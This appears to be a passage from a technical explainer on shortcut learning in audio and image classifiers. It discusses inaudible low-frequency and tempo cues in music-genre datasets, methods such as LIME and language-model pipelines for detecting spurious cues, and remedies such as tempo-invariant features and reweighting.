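Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, examined these calculations and found that 12 of the 85 bands were centred below 20 Hz, too low for people to hear. A decision tree that received only those 12 numbers predicted the genre with a mean recall of 60.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. That is close to the accuracy that GTZAN's makers had reported for a system that used audible sound.

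To test whether the full systems relied on these bands, they filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, which leaves at most a thousandth of the power. They could not hear any difference. They did not filter the training recordings or retrain the systems. The table shows the mean recall of three systems, first on a random split, then on a split that had no artist in both the training and test sets and omitted 70 repeated or distorted recordings.

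| Scattering features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Artists separated | Artists separated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

The 47.6-point drop, from 79.2% to 31.6%, may overstate how much of the original score came from inaudible sound. The features are logarithms, so removing almost all the energy in a band changes that band's value greatly, perhaps to one that never occurred in training. The classifiers in the table were support vector machines that compared each new recording with stored ones by their overall distance. A large change in 12 of the 85 numbers could upset that comparison even if the other 73 were enough to identify the genre.

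Experiments by Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues (2019) help answer this objection. They applied a similar filter to the test recordings for all 3,840 systems. With most types of scattering features, decision trees lost about 61% of their mean recall on average. A tree tests one feature at a time and uses only the features it selected in training, so unusual values in unselected bands could not have affected it. The trees must have selected features that the filter changed.

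The same experiments show that the filter did not damage the music in general. Mean recall fell by an average of 41% to 57% of its original value, depending on the type of scattering feature, but by less than 4% with each of the other eight feature sets. Some of those sets leave out everything below the range of hearing by design.

Recall for hip-hop fell by only 5.5%, the least of any genre, while recall for jazz fell by 37.2%. These results count against the idea that very low frequencies are a real sign of some genres, such as hip-hop with its deep bass drums.

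The source of the inaudible sound is still unclear. Recording equipment or conditions are plausible sources, because recordings by the same artist would tend to share them. The decision tree's results fit this idea. Its mean recall fell from 60.4% on the random split to 22.5% when the artists were separated. Much of what it learned from the 12 frequency bands was therefore of little use for new artists.

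### Two confounders, two effects on the ranking

A researcher who only wants to know which system is best may not mind if every score is too high. To see whether the order changes too, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues used Kendall's tau (*τ*), the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, (1 − *τ*)/2 of the pairs switch order.

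| Change to the ordinary test | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|
| Only unseen artists | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Filtered below 20 Hz | 0.52 | 24% |
| Both | 0.45 | 27.5% |

Removing familiar artists lowered most scores but mostly kept their order. Filtering reordered the systems much more, because it affected only those whose features contained the inaudible bands. With two-layer scattering features, for example, a simple method called naive Bayes had the lowest mean recall of seven algorithms on the ordinary test and the highest after filtering. (The eighth algorithm was close to guessing throughout.)

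Tau counts only changes of order and ignores how far apart the scores are, so the high tau for artists need not contradict Flexer's finding that an artist filter erased the differences between methods. The 2019 systems also ranged from near chance to very good, and most pairs differed too much to change places. Among a few similar systems, the artist effect could still determine which one comes first.

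### Do the two confounders overlap?

If inaudible sound helps a system partly by identifying artists, then testing on unseen artists and filtering out the inaudible sound should remove some of the same advantage. An experimenter can check this with a factorial design, testing each trained system on the ordinary test set, on unseen artists, on filtered sound, and on filtered sound from unseen artists.

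Let *y* be the ordinary score, *y*₁ and *y*₂ the scores after each intervention alone, and *y*₁₂ the score after both. The sum of the separate losses is

Δ_A = (*y* − *y*₁) + (*y* − *y*₂),

and the actual loss from both together is

Δ_R = *y* − *y*₁₂.

If Δ_R − Δ_A is zero, the losses from the two interventions add up. If it is negative, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the confounders overlap. If it is positive, the interventions reinforce each other.

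The one-layer system from 2016 provides an example. Its four scores, in percent, were *y* = 79.20, *y*₁ = 54.96 with artists separated, *y*₂ = 31.60 after filtering, and *y*₁₂ = 22.42 after both. Therefore

Δ_A = 24.24 + 47.60 = 71.84,

Δ_R = 79.20 − 22.42 = 56.78,

Δ_R − Δ_A = −15.06.

By this measure, the confounders overlap by about 15 points. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 2016 scores come from two separately trained systems, one for each split, a problem the regulated bootstrap was designed to avoid. When Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues applied the formula to the 2019 systems, the result was usually negative for scattering features and close to zero for the others. They interpret the negative values as an overlap, since recordings by the same artist were probably made under similar conditions.

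The formula can also give a negative result when the confounders are unrelated. If the losses in the example had been additive, the final score would have been 79.20 − 71.84 = 7.36%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Once one intervention has removed most of a system's advantage over guessing, the other can lower its score only a little further.

Suppose instead that each intervention leaves a fixed share of the score. Separating the artists leaves 54.96/79.20, or 69%, and filtering leaves 31.60/79.20, or 40%. If these shares multiply, the final score should be 79.20 × 0.694 × 0.399 ≈ 21.9%, close to the actual 22.4%. This would mean the two effects barely overlap. Multiplying is at least as reasonable as adding, because the artist effect in the 2019 data was closer to a fixed share than to a fixed number of points. The decision tree that received only the inaudible bands is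 better evidence that those bands are connected to the artists, because it did much worse when the artists were separated.

### Why a fresh dataset may not expose a shortcut

An experimenter can also test a trained classifier on a different dataset instead of re-splitting the original one. This is a good test if the shortcut does not work in the new dataset, but datasets from the same source are likely to share shortcuts.

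Extended Ballroom, described in *The Extended Ballroom Dataset* (Marchand and Peeters, 2016), is such a case. Marchand and Peeters wanted more tracks with better sound, so they downloaded 4,180 excerpts, with labels and tempos, from the website that had supplied Ballroom. The collection has 13 dances, including the original eight.

Sturm and Flexer retested their seven classifiers on newer recordings from this collection. Each classifier's accuracy fell by only 3.7 to 7.5 points, although stretching the original test recordings had cut accuracy to about chance. The website still sold music for ballroom dancing, where each dance has its usual tempo, so a classifier that relied on tempo could do well.

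Marchand and Peeters found 343 of Ballroom's 698 tracks in the extended collection, going by titles and identification numbers. Sturm and Flexer had trained on 70% of Ballroom, so about 240 of their 3,484 new test recordings were probably tracks from the training data, in better sound quality. But these repeats explain little of the result. Even if the best classifier labelled all 240 correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be about 66%, compared with 68.2% overall.

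An experimenter can train a one-cue baseline on the old collection and test it on the new one to check in advance whether the new collection is likely to expose a suspected shortcut. If a tempo-only classifier trained on Ballroom did as well on Extended Ballroom, a system that relied on tempo could do well there too. Recordings from social dances or beginners' classes might be a better test if their tempos vary more within each dance.

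A large drop on a new collection doesn't prove a shortcut either. Sturm and Flexer note that genre classifiers often do much worse on other collections, and that people labeling different collections may use a word like "rock" differently. Sound quality can also differ. Marchand and Peeters advise against merging the two ballroom collections for that reason, and the difference in quality might explain some of the small losses here.

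Researchers also need to be careful when they split Extended Ballroom into training and test sets, because Marchand and Peeters list 248 exact repetitions in it and 257 cases in which two excerpts are different versions of the same piece. These duplicates and versions may partly explain why the classifiers that look up similar recordings scored higher after Sturm and Flexer retrained them on a random part of this collection. The main reason may be that they had about five times as much training data, but such a classifier can also find a copy of the test recording in that data. Keeping all copies and versions of a piece on the same side of the split would remove that advantage.

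## Search for shortcuts nobody has listed

An intervention can show whether a classifier relies on a cue, but only if someone already suspects that cue. Competition rules made tempo easy to suspect in Ballroom, but Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues found the inaudible sound in GTZAN only by working through the calculations behind the features. This kind of analysis is much harder with a large network that learns its own features.

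Researchers have built software that looks for possible shortcuts. Some tools map which parts of an input affected a decision, some group similar maps or errors, and some use a language model to propose cues or describe what examples have in common.

### Mapping a single decision

An attribution map takes in a trained classifier and one input, and returns a score for each part of the input. The score estimates how much that part contributed to the label. Some methods compute it from the network's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. Others only need to run the classifier. LIME, a popular example, makes thousands of copies of the input with random parts masked, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits the linear model

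*g* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ,

where *zᵢ* is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is masked. The weight *wᵢ* is the score of part *i*.

A sum of separate weights can't represent every rule. Suppose a classifier predicts "Jive" whenever it detects at least one of two drum fills. If a clip contains both, masking either one alone changes nothing, so a method that masks one part at a time would give both a score of zero. LIME masks several parts at once and would give the fills weight, but its formula has no term to show that either one is enough.

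In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear model with a random forest, a large set of decision trees, which can represent such rules. To test whether the forest could expose a shortcut, they added a cough to every "happy" utterance in a collection of emotional speech and trained a network on the result. The network's AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 without the coughs. They silenced random 100-millisecond segments of each recording and fitted the forest to the network's outputs. The resulting scores identified the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

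In the paper's example, the cough also had some importance for a network trained on the original speech, though less than the word "great". This is probably because the training data contained few coughs and the network reacted to an unfamiliar sound. A highlighted cough therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut.

These maps are also poorly suited to a cue like tempo, which lies in the spacing between sounds rather than at a particular moment, as a cough does. A classifier that used tempo and one that used rhythmic patterns could both produce maps that highlight the drumbeats. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a similar problem in medicine. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that reveal it, so a clinician might look at the highlighted region and see nothing suspicious.

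### When the map is wrong

*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME on a network that detects singing. The researchers drew shapes on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, until the network detected singing where there was none. LIME correctly highlighted the drawings.

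They then changed the network's labels with adversarial perturbations and divided each spectrogram into 20 segments. If LIME had found the segments that mattered, applying the perturbation only to its top three should usually have changed the label too. This worked in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the change. Choosing the segments where the perturbation was largest nearly always worked better. In another test, a perturbation in a single segment was enough to change the label, and LIME picked that segment less than half the time. LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well the linear model fits, was only slightly higher for the right explanations than for the wrong ones.

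Adversarial perturbations are unlike natural cues, so these figures don't measure LIME's error rate on ordinary recordings. But a user who had seen only the drawings would have trusted LIME too much. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) had already found that an audio version of LIME changed its explanations depending on what filled the masked parts and how many masked copies it used.

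Maps can also highlight a cue that the classifier ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images and trained networks on them. Adding the cue to other images changed the networks' prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, compared with less than 10% in comparison networks, which confirmed that the first group relied on the cue. They then measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical.

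On hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not. On dog photographs, the scores for the two groups of networks were nearly the same, at 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81 respectively. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, and 3 among those who also saw any of three kinds of explanation. It fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about possible cues and used a tool that measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept. Explanations made people more cautious,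 but only those who knew what to look for tended to reject the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

Newer studies have found large differences between explanation methods, and between ways of judging them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) studied a network that detects faulty machines by their sound. They removed one of five frequency bands at a time and checked whether removing bands with higher scores changed the output more. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for occlusion, which masks patches of the spectrogram, and 0.40 to 0.54 for three gradient-based methods. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because both remove parts of the sound.

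Bolaños and colleagues found in 2025 that two tests could give opposite rankings of explanation methods. For networks that counted kick drums, SHAP did best when they measured how far the output fell after masking the top-scoring segments, but worst when they compared its scores with the known positions of the kicks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of removal tests also depend on the size of the parts removed and on what replaces them.

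*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, to test whether the importance that methods assign to real concepts falls as networks come to rely on the shortcut. The paper's own method tracked this reliably across datasets, but three variants of an existing method did not. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) compared each input's scores with those of a reference population. In classifiers that take both an image and text, this comparison detected 81.0% of the cases in which a planted text cue had driven the answer, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets.

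### Grouping maps and errors

Each map describes one decision, so studying a whole dataset means comparing many maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, groups a dataset's maps into clusters by similar layout, and a person then interprets the clusters. A cue that is always in the same corner should form a clear cluster, but one that moves around may not. Two different cues in the same place may also be grouped together.

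*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) presents a more elaborate version that compares maps from three networks. The first is the network under investigation. The second learns the same labels from data in which the suspected attribute, such as a person's gender, is balanced. The third learns to predict that attribute.

The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the cells by their scores in each map. It then removes from the other two networks' ranks whatever the balanced network's ranks can predict. If the remainders still correlate, the network under investigation is emphasising the same places as the one that predicts the attribute. The method calculates how much each cell contributes to this correlation, then describes every image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns.

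Achara and colleagues tested it on five datasets in which they had created strong correlations. In CelebA, for example, they trained on 4,500 dark-haired men and 4,500 blond women, but only 500 dark-haired women and 500 blond men. The cells that supported the hair-colour task were mostly around the hair, and those linked to gender were mostly lower down, around the clothing and background. The network mislabelled nine of the ten images that best matched one pattern. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed blond people. This is an extreme case, because they chose to show the two patterns with the highest error rates.

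The researchers masked 32 of the 256 cells in a coarser grid to test whether the highlighted cells affected the answers. The table gives the results for a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | Cells masked | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap (points) |
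|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | Shortcut | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| | Task | −18.5 | +40.3 |
| | Random | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | Shortcut | +1.1 | −7.3 |
| | Task | −11.3 | +21.4 |
| | Random | −6.5 | +23.2 |
| Tissue slides, medical centre | Shortcut | −3.5 | +7.9 |
| | Task | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| | Random | −3.6 | +4.3 |

Masking the shortcut cells narrowed the gap for the X-rays but not for the birds or the tissue slides. It should have narrowed the gap for all three if the cells contained the whole shortcut. Achara and colleagues suggest that differences in staining and scanners affect a whole slide, so no set of cells contains them. A cell can also count towards a shortcut pattern because both networks ranked it unusually low, in which case neither may have used it much.

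The method can separate several forms of one shortcut, but someone has to name and label the attribute first. Achara and colleagues recommend using slice discovery to find attributes worth checking. Slice-discovery methods take test items, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, and return groups of items, called slices, in which errors are common. One of these methods, DOMINO, also describes each slice in words.

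A slice shows which items a classifier gets wrong, but not why. Errors on cows on beaches may point to a shortcut, while blurred photographs may just be difficult to classify. Slice discovery also needs errors, and DeSPerF-BALLROOM mislabelled only about two test recordings per dance. The tempos of those recordings were a clue to the shortcut, but grouping the recordings by instrument would probably not have revealed it.

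### Naming the sounds that recur

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) combines time maps with automatic descriptions. Its clips of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids come from AudioSet, a collection in which people have marked when each sound occurs. The study pairs each target sound with another that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause.

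For each pair of sounds, the researchers built two datasets. With applause and laughter, for example, every applause clip in one dataset also contained laughter, and none did in the other. The clips of the other four sounds were identical in both datasets and contained no laughter. Each dataset had 500 clips per class, 80% of them for training. They trained one network on each of the ten datasets. They counted a shortcut as learned if a network trained with the extra sound scored significantly higher on test clips that contained it than on clips that did not. The score is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other clips combined.

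| Target and planted sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Difference (points) | Difference for a network trained without the sound | Planted sound as the pipeline named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 7.5 | −9.8 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 17.6 | 8.3 | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 13.0 | 0.6 | Male speech |
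| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 26.8 | 0.0 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | −0.6 | −3.5 | Not named |

The networks learned four of the five shortcuts. The effects on the targets were twice as large as the differences in the table, because half the score comes from the other clips, which were the same in both tests. Recall for liquids, for example, fell by about 54 points when there was no female speech.

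However, the target clips with and without the extra sound were different recordings, so one set could be easier than the other. The bird clips with wind were 8.3 points easier for a comparison network that had not learned from windy clips, so the wind shortcut may account for only about half of the 17.6 points. The applause clips with laughter were harder for the comparison network, so the effect of the laughter shortcut may be larger than the measured 7.5 points.

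The pipeline scored the segments of 30 clips per class with the random-forest method, kept the most important 10% of each clip, and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models, which accept sound and produce text, then described what remained. A text-only language model condensed each model's descriptions into five concepts per class, looking for concepts that recurred within the class and were absent from the other classes. The pipeline kept a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it.

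It clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", although one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified it as wind. It reported no clock for the dog network, which had not learned that shortcut, and no planted sound for any of the five networks trained without one.

Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but the pipeline returned other odd concepts. For applause without laughter, it listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and for dogs with clocks it listed "sneezing". The researchers think the audio-language models mistook applause for an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched sounds for sneezes. The beep may have been music cut off abruptly. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut that nobody planted, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. An investigator who did not know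 which sounds were planted would have to check all of these concepts.

### Planted and natural shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what a search method should find. In a natural dataset, they often cannot tell whether a method that finds nothing has missed a shortcut or there was none to find. Researchers who plant a shortcut still have to check that the network learned it, because a network can ignore a planted cue, as the dog network ignored the clock.

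Five pairs of sounds is a small sample. Even if we count the wind as found, which makes four successes out of four, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. At the same level, with no false alarms in six networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. The researchers also tried six cut-offs for importance and two kinds of masking, and the main results come from one combination. If they chose that combination because it found the planted sounds, it may do less well on new ones.

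Natural shortcuts can also be harder to find than planted ones. Each of the planted sounds was audible, had an ordinary name and occurred in every training clip of its class. The sound below 20 Hz in GTZAN is inaudible, so models trained to describe what people hear would probably miss it. Tempo would also be difficult to find, because the pipeline silences nine-tenths of each clip, which would remove most of the beats a model needs to judge it.

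*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger benchmark of 130 image-recognition systems with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each system combines an object detector with a detector for a second attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers its score if the attribute is missing. The researchers wrote these rules, so they know which attribute each system relies on. But the benchmark may be less realistic, because a network that learns a shortcut in training may follow a much less tidy rule.

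### Asking a language model for suspects

A language model can also propose cues from its general knowledge. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study models that accept images and text. For each object, GPT-4 listed 32 things that often appear near it, and further questions removed unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object. For each remaining cue, a detection program ranked real photographs by how clearly the cue was visible. The researchers then asked a model whether it saw the object in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. For every object, they reported the cue that made the largest difference to the model's answers.

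The table gives averages for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Object present, cue visible: said yes | Object present, no cue: said yes | Object absent, cue visible: said yes | Object absent, no cue: said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
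| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Reporting the largest difference exaggerates the effect. Suppose that 20 independent cues have no influence on a model that is right 90% of the time. With 100 photographs at each end of a ranking, the difference for one cue has a standard error of 4.2 points, and the largest of the 20 differences would average about 8 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and report that the signals are statistically significant. Some of the 10 to 20 points in the first two columns may still come from choosing the largest difference.

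The photographs also differ in more than the cue. A fire hydrant on a street may be larger or more typical than one in a warehouse. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe SpurLens as measuring correlation, not the cue's effect on the answer. Hosseini and colleagues did run one intervention, but they removed the parts of the image that showed the object and left the cue unchanged. On COCO, LLaVA still reported the object in 40.0% of the images with a visible cue and 16.4% of those without one.

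SAIA, a program by Li and colleagues, makes its own test images. A language model proposes an attribute, generates or edits pictures to test it, and compares the classifier's scores. It then predicts which new pictures will score high or low, and revises its explanation if the predictions fail. When SAIA investigated a teddy bear detector, it first suggested that the detector responded to educational settings, then found that pictures of children interacting directly with the bear scored highest. SAIA also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Editing one attribute of a picture is an intervention, but two newly generated sets of pictures may differ in unintended ways.

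UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method from August 2026, separates the search for shortcuts from the test of whether a classifier uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns in the wording. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can identify exactly which texts contain it. They keep patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. After this filtering, they edit the remaining patterns out of sentences to see whether a classifier's answers change.

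On MultiNLI, this search produced the ten cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on BERT and RoBERTa. One cue was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, yet neither classifier relied on it.

They also searched a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns contained words for groups of people, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's makers had labelled by hand. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults. All ten patterns affected both classifiers when edits could remove several patterns at once, and nine affected BERT when each edit had to remove one pattern and keep the others.

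The search found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews. Thirteen were common enough to test, and none of those had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express sentiment are part of what the label means. The result does not show that the classifiers ignore such words, because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other words could still convey it.

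The tests depend on the quality of the edits. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and removing several patterns together can exaggerate the effect of each one. The search can't find cues that no short program can detect, such as a general writing style.

### From a suspect to a test

Cues found by these searches still need to be tested with an intervention, because a cue can appear on a map, in a slice or in a list of correlations without affecting the classifier's answers. For the bird network, "continuous sound" could mean wind, traffic or microphone hiss. An experimenter could mix recorded wind into windless clips, some with birds and some without, check that listeners can still hear the original sounds, and repeat this with equally loud traffic noise. If only the wind produces more "Bird" answers for clips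 without birds, the network probably relies on something specific to wind. If the traffic noise has the same effect, the cue is probably steady noise in general. If neither changes the answers for those clips, the network may still use wind together with birdsong, which the clips with birds would help to reveal.

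## Remove the shortcut and test again

Once an intervention has shown that a classifier relies on a shortcut, its developers can try to break the link between the cue and the label, most directly by hiding the cue from the classifier. They can also change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, or keep the data and give more weight during training to examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. Any of these repairs can fail, and even a successful one may leave the classifier relying on a second cue.

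### Describe the rhythm without the tempo

As early as 2004, Gouyon and colleagues described the Ballroom recordings in a way that didn't depend on tempo. Their program looked for each recording's tick, the fastest pulse that coincides with the notes. It then measured how strongly the music repeated after one tick, two ticks and so on up to ten. They kept the ten strengths and discarded the durations. Stretching a recording by 5% also stretches its tick by 5%, so the ten strengths stay the same as long as the program finds the same tick.

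On the ordinary test, a nearest-neighbour classifier using these ten numbers was right 51.2% of the time, 31 points below the 82.3% reached with the listed tempo alone. A developer who chose systems by that score would therefore put the tempo back. With both the tempo and the ten numbers, the classifier scored 75.5%, still less than with tempo alone. Gouyon and colleagues found that the two descriptions tend to lead to errors on the same recordings. Classifying by tempo often confuses rumba with samba, and with the ten numbers alone the classifier identified only 37% of the rumbas.

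This method depends on finding the right tick, and later steps cannot correct a mistake. *Tempo-Invariant Processing of Rhythm with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Elowsson, 2018) proposes a design that avoids this separate step. It arranges the pulses in the music by the logarithm of their rate, so a change of tempo shifts the whole pattern without changing its shape. Suppose a rumba has pulses at 52, 104 and 208 per minute, and the scale has 24 positions for each doubling. Neighbouring peaks are then 24 positions apart, and slowing the music by 5% moves each peak by 24 × log₂ 1.05, or about 1.7 positions. In the features of Sturm's network, DeSPerF-BALLROOM, by contrast, the same stretch moved one peak by 5 inputs and another by 38. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it can detect a shifted pattern without learning it again.

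*Downbeat Tracking with Tempo-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Di Giorgi, Mauch and Levy, 2020) presents and tests a related system that finds the first beat of each bar. The system learns each rhythmic pattern once, and a fixed calculation stretches the pattern to 25 tempos between 30 and 240 BPM. The layers before this step process only a quarter of a second of sound at a time, which is too short to learn a rhythm at a particular speed.

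The researchers trained the system on 160 drum patterns at their original tempos, then tested it on the same patterns with different drum sounds and at 27 speeds, from 0.71 to 1.41 times the original. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of downbeats found with the share of reported downbeats that were right. The system scored 0.89 in both training and testing, while an ordinary convolutional network dropped from 0.89 in training to 0.54 in testing. The system also did better than the ordinary network on recordings from the Ballroom and GTZAN datasets, although it had half as many parameters.

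A dance classifier built on this system could still use tempo as a shortcut. The system reports a tempo with every downbeat, and the next layer could learn that a response at 172 BPM means "Jive". Di Giorgi and colleagues mention ballroom dances as labels that a model could learn to associate with one precise tempo. To prevent this, the developers would have to discard which tempo matched, for example by keeping only the strongest response across all 25.

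Hiding the tempo also leaves the other cues in place. *Musical Tempo and Key Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks with Directional Filters* (2019) describes an experiment on Ballroom by Pons, Lidy and Serra. A network whose filters extended only along the time axis reached 81.8%, about the same as the tempo-only baseline. A network whose filters extended only across frequencies, which are better suited to detecting instruments than rhythm, reached 59.6%. A network with both kinds of filter reached 87%.

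Restricting the filters does not reliably hide a cue either. In the 2019 paper's experiments, a deep network with frequency-only filters estimated the tempo correctly for up to 63% of the validation recordings. The paper suggests that the network could do this because its pooling layers merged neighbouring moments in time.

### Stretch the training recordings at random

Developers who cannot remove tempo from the input can try to make it useless for predicting the label by stretching the training recordings. The amount of stretching has to vary from one recording to the next, because stretching them all equally leaves the rumbas slower than the jives.

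Even random stretching can leave the link between tempo and label intact if the range is too narrow. Suppose software multiplies the length of each recording by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A rumba at 104 BPM then falls between 87 and 130 BPM, and a jive at 172 BPM between 143 and 215. A classifier that outputs "Jive" above 136 BPM and "Rumba" below it would still be right every time. If the factors instead range from 0.5 to 2, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best rule based on tempo alone is right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

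A link of 68% might be weak enough. In the invented collection of rumbas and jives, the classifier switched to rhythm once tempo matched the dance less often than the rhythm reading did, which was 80% of the time. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found something similar in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In training, a formatting marker tended to appear in the prompts of tasks that needed a search tool. When at least 80% of the examples with the marker needed the tool, the agents clearly learned to search whenever the marker appeared, even for mathematics problems. At 70% or less, the habit largely disappeared. It is not known whether other cues have the same threshold.

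To break the link completely, the developers could pick a target tempo at random for each recording, regardless of the dance, and speed the recording up or slow it down to match. But this can create a new shortcut. To reach 130 BPM, a waltz at 87 has to be sped up by about half, and a quickstep at 204 has to be slowed by more than a third. Software leaves different artefacts when it speeds music up and when it slows it down, so the artefacts would now predict the dance. Generating the music from scores at the chosen tempos avoids the problem. With real recordings, the developers can check for it by training one classifier to predict the dance from the new tempos and another to predict it from measures of sound quality, both of which should score near chance.

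Training on slightly faster and slower copies of the data helps mostly at nearby tempos. Di Giorgi and colleagues also trained their ordinary network with two extra versions of each drum pattern, one 2.7% faster and one 2.7% slower. This improved the network's results, but it still did best near the tempos in its training data.

### Choose which examples to keep

Another way to weaken a correlation is to discard some of the examples that follow it. This is easy if someone has recorded the cue for every example, but usually nobody has. Methods for shrinking datasets might help without those records, because many of them rank examples by difficulty. If cows on beaches are harder to classify than cows on grass, keeping the difficult examples should weaken the link between cows and grass.

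Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this idea on ten datasets, using five difficulty scores and several rules for choosing examples. They measured each subset's bias by the largest value of P(cue | label)/P(cue). If grass appears in half of all photographs but in 95% of those with cows, the value is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A value of 1 means the cue and label are not linked. In one dataset of car photographs, the bias was 1.92 in random subsets containing 10% of the images and 1.54 in the 10% that were hardest for a trained network.

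Less biased subsets did not always produce better classifiers. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the images or texts.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest examples | Easiest examples | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

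Keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds but made results worse on the other two datasets. The hardest examples can include mislabelled items and unusual ones that a network learns little from. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected small subsets with the same number of examples per group, subsets of the hardest examples did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, although their bias was the same. Balancing the groups also requires labels for the cue, which the difficulty scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

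### Give the exceptions more weight

Developers can keep all the examples and change how training uses them. The table uses 1,000 invented recordings, in which tempo matches the dance 95% of the time, to show why they might do this. The loss is the average training error in each group.

| Group | Recordings | Classifier A: accuracy (loss) | Classifier B: accuracy (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rumbas | 475 | 98.9% (0.05) | 84% (0.40) |
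| Fast rumbas | 25 | 20% (1.60) | 84% (0.40) |
| Slow jives | 25 | 40% (1.00) | 84% (0.40) |
| Fast jives | 475 | 98.9% (0.05) | 84% (0.40) |
| All recordings | 1,000 | 95.5% (0.11) | 84% (0.40) |

Classifier A has an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 20%. Ordinary training selects A over B because A has a lower average loss.

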